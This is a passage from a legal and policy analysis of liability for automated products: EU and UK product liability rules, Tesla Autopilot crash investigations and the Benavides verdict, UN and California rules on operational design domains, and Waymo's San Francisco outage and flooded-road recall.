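Under the 1985 rules, a maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The new Directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software under the maker's control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A maker that can still send updates remains in control. So if the robot's logs show that customers often send it out in snow, the maker can't safely ignore this use just because it has already sold the robot.

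The Directive also covers products that learn. A robot might learn from its delivery times to prefer an unswept alley because fewer people are in the way. According to the preamble, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service can take on the maker's liability. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial only if it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. A courier firm that rewrites the software to remove a snow lock might meet this test, but it might not if the maker had predicted in its risk assessment that customers would do so. This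 fits the idea that makers should guard against foreseeable misuse, but it could also tempt a maker to leave the prediction out of its risk assessment.

#### Proof

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier when evidence is lacking. Courts must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

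Insurers that take over a victim's rights can use the same rules. This should help the German insurers whose claims against makers have often failed for lack of proof.

A victim's own carelessness may reduce what the maker owes them, but someone else's carelessness doesn't. This second rule may be the most important one in the Directive for use outside the domain. If the robot was defective, the maker has to pay the pedestrian in full, even if the courier firm was also careless.

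### The Consumer Protection Act and its review

Part 1 of the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the 1985 European rules and remains in force after Brexit. Under section 3, a product is defective if its safety is not what "persons generally are entitled to expect". According to 2TG (2022), a set of barristers' chambers, courts must consider circumstances including marketing, instructions and warnings, and what people might reasonably be expected to do with the product. The Act doesn't use the phrase "foreseeable misuse", but the last of these circumstances is broad enough to include it.

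Warnings may carry more weight under this Act than under the new Directive. According to Henderson Chambers' *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* (2022), sensible marketing and instructions can make a potentially dangerous product safe, while poor ones can be a reason to find it unsafe. A clear instruction to a professional courier firm not to use the robot in snow would therefore help the robot's maker, but much less so if the maker's advertisement showed the robot driving through snow.

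English courts may also consider how easily the maker could have avoided the risk, but a claimant doesn't have to prove that a better design existed. This follows from two High Court decisions about hip implants, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018). According to 2TG, the Supreme Court approved their approach in *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), another hip case, although it didn't need to do so to decide the case. The claimants lost all three cases.

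The claimant bears the burden of proof and, according to the legal directory Legal 500, a court can't reverse it under the Act. Timing is another obstacle, because courts assess whether the product was defective at the time the maker supplied it. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) raises the concern that this could leave people with no claim for latent defects in new technologies.

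According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the consultation on reforming the Act opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final recommendations late in 2027. It provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products however the maker delivers them, and to clarify who is liable after a substantial modification. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. These changes would bring UK law much closer to EU law, but they would need legislation, so they are unlikely to help anyone injured in the next couple of years.

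The Law Commission also wants a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect. That framework would be a good place to state that a clear warning doesn't protect a maker from liability if it could cheaply have blocked a foreseeable use.

### A delivery robot in the snow

Now suppose the courier firm sends the robot out in snow, against the manual's instructions. The robot has a temperature sensor and receives local forecasts, but the maker didn't use either to keep it in the depot. The robot fails to stop on a slope and breaks a pedestrian's hip, causing a loss of 100,000 in the local currency. The maker sold the robot in 2027, and the EU country concerned has adopted the Directive.

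The pedestrian can sue the courier firm for negligence in all three legal systems, and should win. But the firm has gone out of business and had no valid insurance, so the claim against the maker matters.

In Texas, the pedestrian's engineer would propose a lock that uses the forecast and the temperature sensor. The maker might reply that the lock would also cancel many safe trips, because pavements are often clear on freezing days. If the jury finds the robot defective but puts 70% of the blame on the firm and 30% on the maker, the pedestrian gets only 30,000, because a defendant normally owes the whole sum only if it is more than half responsible.

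In the EU country, the maker would owe the full 100,000 for the same defect. The defect might also be easier to prove. EU machinery law, which probably covers a pavement robot, requires makers to allow for foreseeable misuse and to reduce risks through design as far as possible before relying on warnings. If the pedestrian shows that the maker broke this rule, the court must presume the robot was defective. The pedestrian may still need an engineer to show the breach.

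British machinery regulations contain much the same requirement, but breaching it is only one factor in deciding whether a product is defective. The UK pedestrian therefore has the hardest time proving the defect. If they succeed, the maker owes them the full 100,000, because the maker and the firm are jointly liable. The maker could claim a contribution from the firm, but the firm has no money left.

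The table shows what the pedestrian can recover from the maker if the court finds the robot defective.

| Division of blame | Texas | EU country | UK |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maker 30%, firm 70% | 30,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Maker 30%, firm 50%, pedestrian 20% | 30,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Maker 60%, firm 40% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The EU and the UK would treat the case differently if the robot had a working snow lock when the maker sold it, and an update disabled the lock by mistake six months later. In the EU, the maker would remain liable because it controls the update. In the UK, the pedestrian might have to prove negligence, because the robot was safe when the maker supplied it and the update may not count as a product. In the United States, the answer could depend on whether the state treats the update as a product.

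If the robot also wrecked a market trader's stall, neither the EU nor the UK regime would cover the stall, because both exclude property used only for business. The trader would need another kind of claim.

The three systems are most likely to agree if the firm deliberately bypasses a sound lock, for instance by feeding the robot a false forecast. The maker has then done what it reasonably could, and the robot probably isn't defective. The pedestrian could claim only against the firm, which has no money, and that is a good reason to require such firms to insure their robots.

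### Is "foreseeable" too vague?

A maker has to choose a design years before any court considers it, and after an accident almost any misuse can look foreseeable. Whether an accident seems foreseeable also depends heavily on how the parties describe it. Snow is foreseeable in most cities, but wet snow that hides a kerb on a steep street at dusk sounds like bad luck. The UK's Act is almost 40 years old, yet the Law Commission describes the reported case law as limited and notes uncertainty about what courts should consider. A written domain can at least give everyone a stated limit to follow.

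That line is often less clear than it seems, as the dispute about "heavy rain" showed. Makers of connected products can also soon learn how customers use them. If the robot's logs show that 3% of trips take place in snow, use in snow is clearly foreseeable because it already happens. Use is harder to predict before the first sale, but a maker can learn more by watching a few courier firms use the robot, preferably in winter.

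Courts can also draw on cases about older products. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce examines how English law applies to new technology. It expects courts to extend existing law to AI step by step, by analogy with earlier decisions, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of its paper. This is more reassuring for cars and delivery robots, which aren't so different from tyres and trucks, than for products with no close predecessor.

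Regulators could remove some of the remaining doubt by listing misuses that makers must prevent, such as starting a motorway feature in town. Under the Directive, a product that broke such a rule would also be presumed defective. The list should be a minimum, because makers would otherwise have little reason to look for misuses that the regulator missed.

It may be harder to predict which precautions a court will consider reasonable. A lock that keeps the robot indoors on every cold day would prevent some accidents, but it would also delay people's medicines. Courts can weigh that delay, but they need evidence of how often the lock would keep the robot indoors needlessly, and engineers charge for producing it. The expense is worthwhile for a broken hip, and perhaps for an insurer with hundreds of similar claims, but usually not for a sprained wrist. A maker could therefore leave out a cheap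 lock and never have to defend the decision.

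## Whether a warning is enough when the maker could have blocked the use

Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented test of whether a maker can rely on a warning. Tesla told drivers in the manual to use it only on certain roads, but the car let them use it on others, and several people have died in crashes there.

Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road the whole time. Users of the features the UK will authorise may look away, which limits the comparison. An Autopilot driver who hits somebody has usually failed to do their job. SAE International expects a lock against use outside the design conditions only from Level 3 up, which gives Tesla a better excuse for leaving one out. If a warning is ever enough, it should be enough for Autopilot, because the driver is already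 supposed to be watching.

### The Williston and Delray Beach crashes

On 7 May 2016, a Model S using Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The lorry was turning left across US-27A, a four-lane road with an earth median. The fullest account is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents.

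The car was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect traffic crossing the car's path, so it didn't brake, and neither did the driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time it had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It had shown him seven visual warnings and sounded six chimes.

According to the manual, Autosteer was only for "highways and limited-access roads". Another passage defined these as roads with entry and exit ramps, which US-27A did not have. Christopher Hart, a board member, pointed out in a separate statement that US-27A is arguably a highway, so even a driver who had read the warning might have thought he was following it. Hart also thought very few owners read the manual.

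The NTSB distinguished between "hard" constraints, which the car imposes, and "soft" ones, which the driver only reads about. The car would not start Autopilot unless the driver had fastened the seat belt, but the type of road was only a soft constraint. The car could have enforced that constraint too, because it already used satellite positioning, commercial map data and a camera that read speed signs to work out what kind of road it was on. Tesla used this information to limit the cruising speed.

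However, Tesla's road categories did not match its manual. The software classed US-27A as a "preferred" road, on which the driver could set a speed of up to 90 mph. It classed a road he had used earlier in the trip as "non-preferred" because that road had no central divider. A lock based on these categories would have kept Autopilot off the earlier road but not off US-27A, where he died. To enforce the manual, Tesla would have had to check for ramps as well as a divider. That was probably feasible, but a car with good location data can still enforce the wrong boundary.

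The board found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The board recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they had designed them for. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to find a way to check that they had done so. NHTSA had already investigated the car's crash-avoidance systems and found no defect.

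Tesla responded to the crash with stronger warnings. In a September 2016 update, it shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel. After three warnings, Autosteer switched off for an hour, or until the driver restarted the car. The timing of the warnings now depended on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph drove under a lorry crossing US 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reports that the five-mile stretch of road where the crash happened had about 34 junctions and private driveways. Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) quotes the National Transportation Safety Board as saying this was the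 third fatal crash it had investigated in which overreliance on Autopilot and the system's design played a part.

The board's finding was similar to the one for Williston, but more critical of Tesla. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* lists among the contributing causes Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was meant for and NHTSA's failure to develop the check that the board had requested.

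The board doesn't assign fault or decide who should pay, and federal law bars its reports from evidence in damages claims over the accidents they cover. Its findings are good evidence that drivers used Autopilot on unsuitable roads and that Tesla knew about it by 2017 at the latest. The courts decide whether that makes Tesla liable.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving his Model S home along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes it as a two-lane rural road with no central divider, where people often walk and vehicles often stop at the roadside. McGee had Autopilot on, which limited the car to 45 mph because he was not on a highway or limited-access road. He pressed the accelerator and sped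 up to 62 mph. A dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator, but Autopilot kept steering.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

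Much of the evidence helped Tesla. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking". He accepted that it was his job to watch the road and that he knew Autopilot would not stop for stop signs. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at 62 mph gave him about 11 seconds to react.

Other evidence helped the claimants. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and did not apply its emergency brakes. In the three months McGee had owned it, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got round this by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. It had locked him out once on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla recorded all this without significantly restricting his use.

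According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which defends Tesla, the claimants argued that the design was defective because the car lacked geofencing to keep Autopilot off roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation against Tesla, as Fortune (2025) reported, but let the others go to trial along with a request for punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that her ruling let a jury find the design defective because Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for.

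#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had settled with the claimants separately. It valued the claimants' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), $19.5 million of this was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Under the new European Directive, a maker found liable for the same defect would owe the whole $129 million in compensation.

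Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported that Tesla, which had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, asked the judge to throw out the verdict. She declined in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals, and a U.S. Chamber of Commerce case page (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

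Part of the appeal concerns how to apply Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom based the cap on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allows up to $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that only Tesla's share should count, which would allow about $128 million. If Tesla won on this point and lost on everything else, it would owe about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues for removing the punitive damages because the jury found the driver mainly responsible. According to Electrek, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to overturn or reduce the award.

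#### What the verdict establishes

The verdict settles what Tesla owes these two claimants, subject to the appeal. It doesn't bind any other jury or mean that every Level 2 system needs a geofence. The claimants blamed several missing features as well as the warnings, so nobody can tell how much of the 33% was for the missing lock, and the size of the punitive award is even weaker evidence about it.

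The verdict shows that a maker can lose even when the manual excluded the road and the driver admits he should have been watching. Judge Bloom's pretrial ruling may be more useful to other courts because it gives reasons, though it doesn't bind them. A decision by the Eleventh Circuit would carry more weight, but Florida's state courts have the final say on Florida law.

### Cases that went Tesla's way

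Juries seldom decide these cases, because courts often dismiss them or the parties settle. Tesla won one that did reach a jury, in California in 2023. The driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School. The passengers claimed that Autopilot had steered the car off a highway, so the main dispute was whether the system had malfunctioned. The jury did not have to decide whether Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, which makes the verdict weak evidence against the argument in *Benavides*.

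*Tesla v. Banner* (2025) is a more useful comparison because it arose from the Delray Beach crash. A Florida appeals court refused to let the driver's family seek punitive damages. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse.

This is hard to reconcile with the $200 million award in *Benavides*, which also applied Florida law. But punitive damages are much harder to win than compensation, since the claimant must prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence. A clear warning may be a good reason not to punish a maker without being a good reason to excuse it from paying for the harm. The Eleventh Circuit could follow *Banner*, cancel the punitive damages and still leave Tesla liable for its $42.6 million share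 of the compensation.

### The 2023 recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every model it had sold in the United States with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) quotes Tesla's admission that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a role, and whether misuse was foreseeable matters in product liability claims.

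Tesla sent the fix as a software update, so owners did not have to bring their cars in. According to a description quoted in Teslarati, the update adds extra checks on the driver when Autosteer is on outside controlled-access highways or approaching traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention eventually lose access to Autosteer. The update takes the type of road into account, but an attentive driver can still use Autosteer on roads it wasn't designed for.

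In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It had identified 20 crashes involving updated cars. It was also concerned that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that testers who covered the cabin camera found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

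The test result is more worrying than the number of crashes. Twenty crashes among two million cars in about four months could be better or worse than before, depending on how far people drove with Autopilot on. But if drivers can cancel an improvement by covering the camera, those most determined to misuse the system are the least likely to benefit from the improvement.

NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to the inquiry. Its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, almost 99%, had received the update. That is a very high rate for a recall, but it is still unknown whether the update reduced misuse.

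### Should Tesla have blocked the use?

Tesla's strongest argument is about the driver, McGee, who was speeding up a car he wasn't watching and knew he was responsible for it. Tesla told the court that car makers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", according to Carscoops. It also relied on SAE International guidance under which the driver of a Level 2 system decides when to use each feature. A lock would also take lane-keeping help away from drivers who keep watching, and they may be safer with it, including on country roads.

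The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that geofencing was not standard in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected it. It warns that a maker could protect itself by leaving out driver assistance, which would lead to more deaths if these systems prevent more crashes than they cause. This is a reasonable concern about very large punitive awards but a less persuasive objection to geofencing. In its brief, the Chamber gives automatic braking as an example of a safety feature with a serious downside, because it can make a car stop for hazards that aren't there, but the Chamber doesn't identify a comparable danger from geofencing.

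A feature can also be uncommon but easy to provide. Since 2017, General Motors had sold cars with Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped, divided highways. McGee's car limited its speed to 45 mph because its software had identified Card Sound Road as the wrong kind of road for Autosteer. Tesla could have used the same information to prevent Autosteer from turning on there.

It is less certain that a lock would have saved Benavides Leon. The claimants' own experts conceded that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But few people would bend down to the floor for long at 62 mph if the car were not steering. The limit in the manual was also meant to exclude hazards such as junctions. The case for a lock is clearer at Williston, where the driver had left both the speed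 and the steering to the car for nearly two minutes before it met crossing traffic.

Whether a lock is worthwhile depends largely on how many drivers pay attention. In the earlier example, a trip outside the domain caused £100 of expected harm, and a £2 lock prevented 90% of it. Suppose the expected harm is £100 only when the driver isn't watching and £1 when the driver is, and that losing the feature costs either driver £3 in convenience. Locking out either driver then costs £5, but it prevents £90 of harm if the driver is inattentive and only 90p if the driver is attentive. On these figures, a lock for everyone is worthwhile if drivers are inattentive on more than about 5% of such trips. Tesla is in the best position to know the real percentage, since its cars record how often drivers ignore their warnings.

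Tesla could use the same records to impose a narrower lock, which makes the argument about freedom much weaker. It could let drivers use Autosteer on ordinary roads until they showed they wouldn't supervise it, then restrict them to motorways and similar roads for several weeks. Putting the car in park would not lift the restriction. Careful drivers would lose nothing, and pedestrians would have some protection from drivers who don't supervise the system. With 23 shutouts in three months, McGee would almost certainly have lost the use of Autosteer on Card Sound Road well before the crash.

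## Whether the system or the person can tell that the domain has ended

A car can use a map to restrict automated driving to motorways, but maps don't show which lanes have flooded this afternoon or which traffic lights have lost power. It would be unfair to hold a driver liable for crossing a limit that nobody in the driving seat could have noticed. The manufacturer has less of an excuse, because it chose both the car's sensors and where the car could drive with them.

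### How makers describe a domain

Makers can describe the conditions in a domain using the common vocabulary in two standards, PAS 1883, published in 2020 by the British standards body BSI, and the international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023. Both sort the conditions into three groups. "Scenery" covers the road and what stands on it, including junctions, lane markings and roadworks. "Environmental conditions" include weather, light and the quality of radio and satellite connections. "Dynamic elements" are the other traffic and the vehicle's own movement, such as its speed.

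The standards define conditions with numbers where possible. In PAS 1883, rain counts as heavy from about 7.6 mm an hour. A court could check that threshold against the nearest weather station's records to help decide whether a driver used a feature in "heavy rain". The threshold would be much less useful to the driver, who can't measure rainfall from the driving seat. The car's rain sensor may not help much either, since it is usually used to set the wiper speed.

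Some limits are hard to write down. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, pointed out in a proposal to UN negotiators that the operational design domain includes no definition of traffic behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A maker might fill in every heading of the standard, and state that its domain includes pedestrians, without mentioning that its software handles only pedestrians who use crossings, because that is a condition about how people behave.

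### What a car can check

To detect that it has left its domain, the system has to keep comparing current conditions with the ones its maker listed. Position, speed and time of day are the easiest to check, because the car measures them directly and can look ahead on the map. Fog is harder, although the car can estimate it from how far its cameras and laser scanners still reach. Standing water is harder still, because the surface looks much the same whether the water is five centimetres deep or fifty. A failed traffic signal is difficult to detect because the cameras pick up only an unlit box, or nothing, so the software needs a map or a good view of the junction to work out that there should be a light.

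False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose that 10 in every million trips meet impassable water, and that a detector recognises 99% of these floods but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other trips. For every million trips, the fleet then gets about 10 real warnings and 1,000 false ones. If the cars stop in their lanes at every warning, they will block the road needlessly about 100 times for each flood they avoid, and a stationary car on a fast road is dangerous too.

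A maker might therefore program the car to slow down and carry on, or to send a question to remote staff before it moves. Both are reasonable ways to deal with a detector that is usually wrong. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used both, and each went wrong in 2025 and 2026.

### Rules that make the vehicle enforce its limits

#### Lane keeping on motorways

The UK's draft safety principles would require vehicles to recognise their own limits, and a UN rule already requires this of one kind of Level 3 feature. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. In the version that took effect in January 2023, the feature may start only on a road that bans pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates opposing traffic, and only if weather and road conditions allow it. The car must also check that the driver is belted in and available. If any of these conditions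 lapses, the car must normally issue a transition demand at once. A motorway feature that started on a town street would break this rule, whatever the driver's reason for activating it.

The regulation distinguishes planned from unplanned events. The end of a motorway is a planned event, so the car must issue its demand early enough to stop before the motorway ends if the driver does nothing. After the minimum 10-second wait, the car should brake at no more than about 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, waiting and braking take more than 500 metres, so the car must issue the demand at least that far before the end.

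In an unplanned event, such as bad weather, roadworks or missing lane markings, the car doesn't have to issue the demand until it detects the problem, and it must keep driving while it waits for the driver. It may slow down, but it shouldn't normally stop. A car that runs into thick fog could therefore drive for 10 seconds or more in conditions it wasn't designed for and still comply. This is better than giving up control immediately, but it means a short time outside the domain doesn't prove that the maker broke the rules. A court would want to know when the car could first have detected the fog.

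#### The new UN regulation

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in general. One is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, lets countries recognise each other's approvals. UN News (2026) reported that the global technical regulation would enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 can't take effect before late January 2027. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

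Makers will have to describe the domain in some detail. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), on the draft global regulation, lists geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. Makers will also have to test the edges of the domain. In *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the software company Foretellix reads Regulation 185 as requiring makers to explain how they chose their test scenarios, including those where the car must start a fallback.

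The rules treat features that rely on a fallback user separately from features that don't. If a fallback user fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. China has a similar rule in a mandatory standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

Negotiators had still not settled how to handle domain exits when they met in Sydney in October 2026, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A British paper raised the question of what should happen to a feature after it leaves its domain, and set out three ways to record the exit when the car has no fallback user. Without a record, nobody can show how long the car drove outside its domain.

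Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a car should abandon a handover and perform a fallback if the user isn't properly engaged when the time allowed for it runs out. They also wanted to let the car give advance notice without starting that countdown. This would be fairer to users, who could put down a book before they were held responsible for the driving.

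There is some disagreement about what to call an exit. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, one proposal would replace "violation" in the official guidance with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The proposed wording is better because snow can end a domain without anyone breaking a rule.

#### California

California regulates robotaxis through permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The deployment rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* require a maker to identify the domain and certify that its vehicles are "designed to be incapable" of driving autonomously outside it. Before applying for a first permit, a maker of ordinary cars must test them for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain.

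The same application has to list restricted conditions, such as bad weather, and explain how the car recognises weather that should make it stop. It must also describe what the car does if it ends up outside the domain anyway. The rules therefore allow for some exits despite the certificate. A maker can honestly certify that a car will not cross a line on a map, but it would be rash to certify that the car will never drive onto black ice.

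A maker can't quietly change the domain later. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that seven kinds of change require a modified permit, including a change in the days of operation. The California DMV can also narrow a domain itself. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a power to restrict fleet size, location, speed and the weather in which vehicles operate when public safety requires it.

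Since July 2026, makers of Level 4 cars have also had to certify that they can respond to emergency officials. When an official sends an emergency geofencing message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This is a sensible way to handle conditions that cars can't detect. A fire chief may know that a street is closed long before any car gets there, and can now temporarily remove it from the domain.

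### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them were crowding the junction outside his apartment and his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

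Waymo had designed the cars for the conditions they met. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut led to so many of these requests at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

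Waymo has not published its staffing figures, but an example with invented numbers shows how quickly a queue can build. Suppose 20 people each answer one request a minute. If 30 requests a minute arrive for half an hour, 300 cars will be waiting at the end of it, and the next car to join the queue will wait 15 minutes. The same team would have no trouble with a power cut that affected only a few streets.

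According to Waymo, a single dark signal was inside the domain. But the company ran out of people to answer the cars' questions, and no car could have detected that with its cameras, since each one was just waiting at a junction for an answer. Only Waymo could see how many were waiting. It had also set up the confirmation requests, and it later decided to pause the service and direct the cars to pull over, all without the passengers' involvement.

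The event is best described as a failure within the written domain, caused by a missing limit. A fleet that depends on remote staff is safe only while enough of them are available, so the domain should limit the number of cars per person on duty, as well as speed and weather. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional outages and revising the requests to suit its larger fleet. The British negotiators have since suggested looking at how a car should perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

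This explanation comes from Waymo, which attributes the requests to "an abundance of caution". A California regulator was also looking into the stalled cars, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

If a stalled taxi had delayed an ambulance, the patient's lawyers could easily have decided whom to sue, because Waymo both developed the driving system and ran the service. The decision would have been harder if a separate company had run the fleet. That company would have been responsible for having too few staff on duty, but the developer would have shared the blame if it had never told the company how many requests to expect in a power cut.

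### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio (The Next Web, 2026). The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed to recall 3,791 driving systems. Nobody was hurt (The Next Web, 2026).

So the car did detect the hazard. Waymo described the defect as a risk that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting such water. A human driver who sees deep water and slowly drives into it can't claim to have been unaware of it, and the maker of a car that does the same is in a similar position.

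It is less clear whether the car was outside its domain. Waymo sets the "approved scope of operation" for its driving system, and on the day of the incident it changed that scope to exclude more conditions in which a fast road might flood. The wording suggests that the trip was within the approved scope that morning, but the same trip a week later might well have been outside it.

A court should use the boundary that applied at the time of the accident, because otherwise makers could redraw it afterwards and present their own failures as domain exits. The later change to the boundary may still help a claimant. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof that a product was defective, but if the maker denies that a precaution was feasible, they may accept the repair as evidence that it was. Waymo made this change to every affected car within a day.

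While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places likely to flood. This interim fix did not make the cars better at judging the depth of water. In effect, it replaced a condition that a car struggles to check with two that are easy to check, the weather and the car's location. A maker could do the same for many difficult conditions, though it would have to cancel some trips that would have been safe. "The car couldn't tell" is therefore a weak defence for a maker, because the maker can often keep the car away from places where a hazard it can't recognise is likely.

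### How quickly people take over

When a Level 3 car detects the end of its domain, the driver still has to take the wheel. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 129 studies of how long this takes. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, and less time if the situation was urgent. The spread between drivers grew as the average rose, so some drivers can take much longer than the average.

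In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent handovers. They asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to take over at various points, sometimes while reading. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest might have been quicker under pressure, but a transition demand at the end of a motorway isn't always alarming either.

By these figures, 10 seconds is enough for most people to take hold of the wheel, but it may not be enough for everyone. If 1% of users needed longer, about 1,000 cars a day would begin stopping by themselves in a country with 100,000 handovers a day, some of them in a motorway lane.

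Drivers may also take the wheel before they can drive well. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A user who takes over after six seconds and clips another car after fifteen has responded in time but may not yet have been in full control. The UK Act's protection for users who have just taken over seems well suited to such cases.

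Most of these experiments probably overestimate how well drivers respond. The volunteers, few of whom were asleep, usually sat in a simulator for about an hour and expected something to happen, whereas a commuter may go for months without an unexpected demand.

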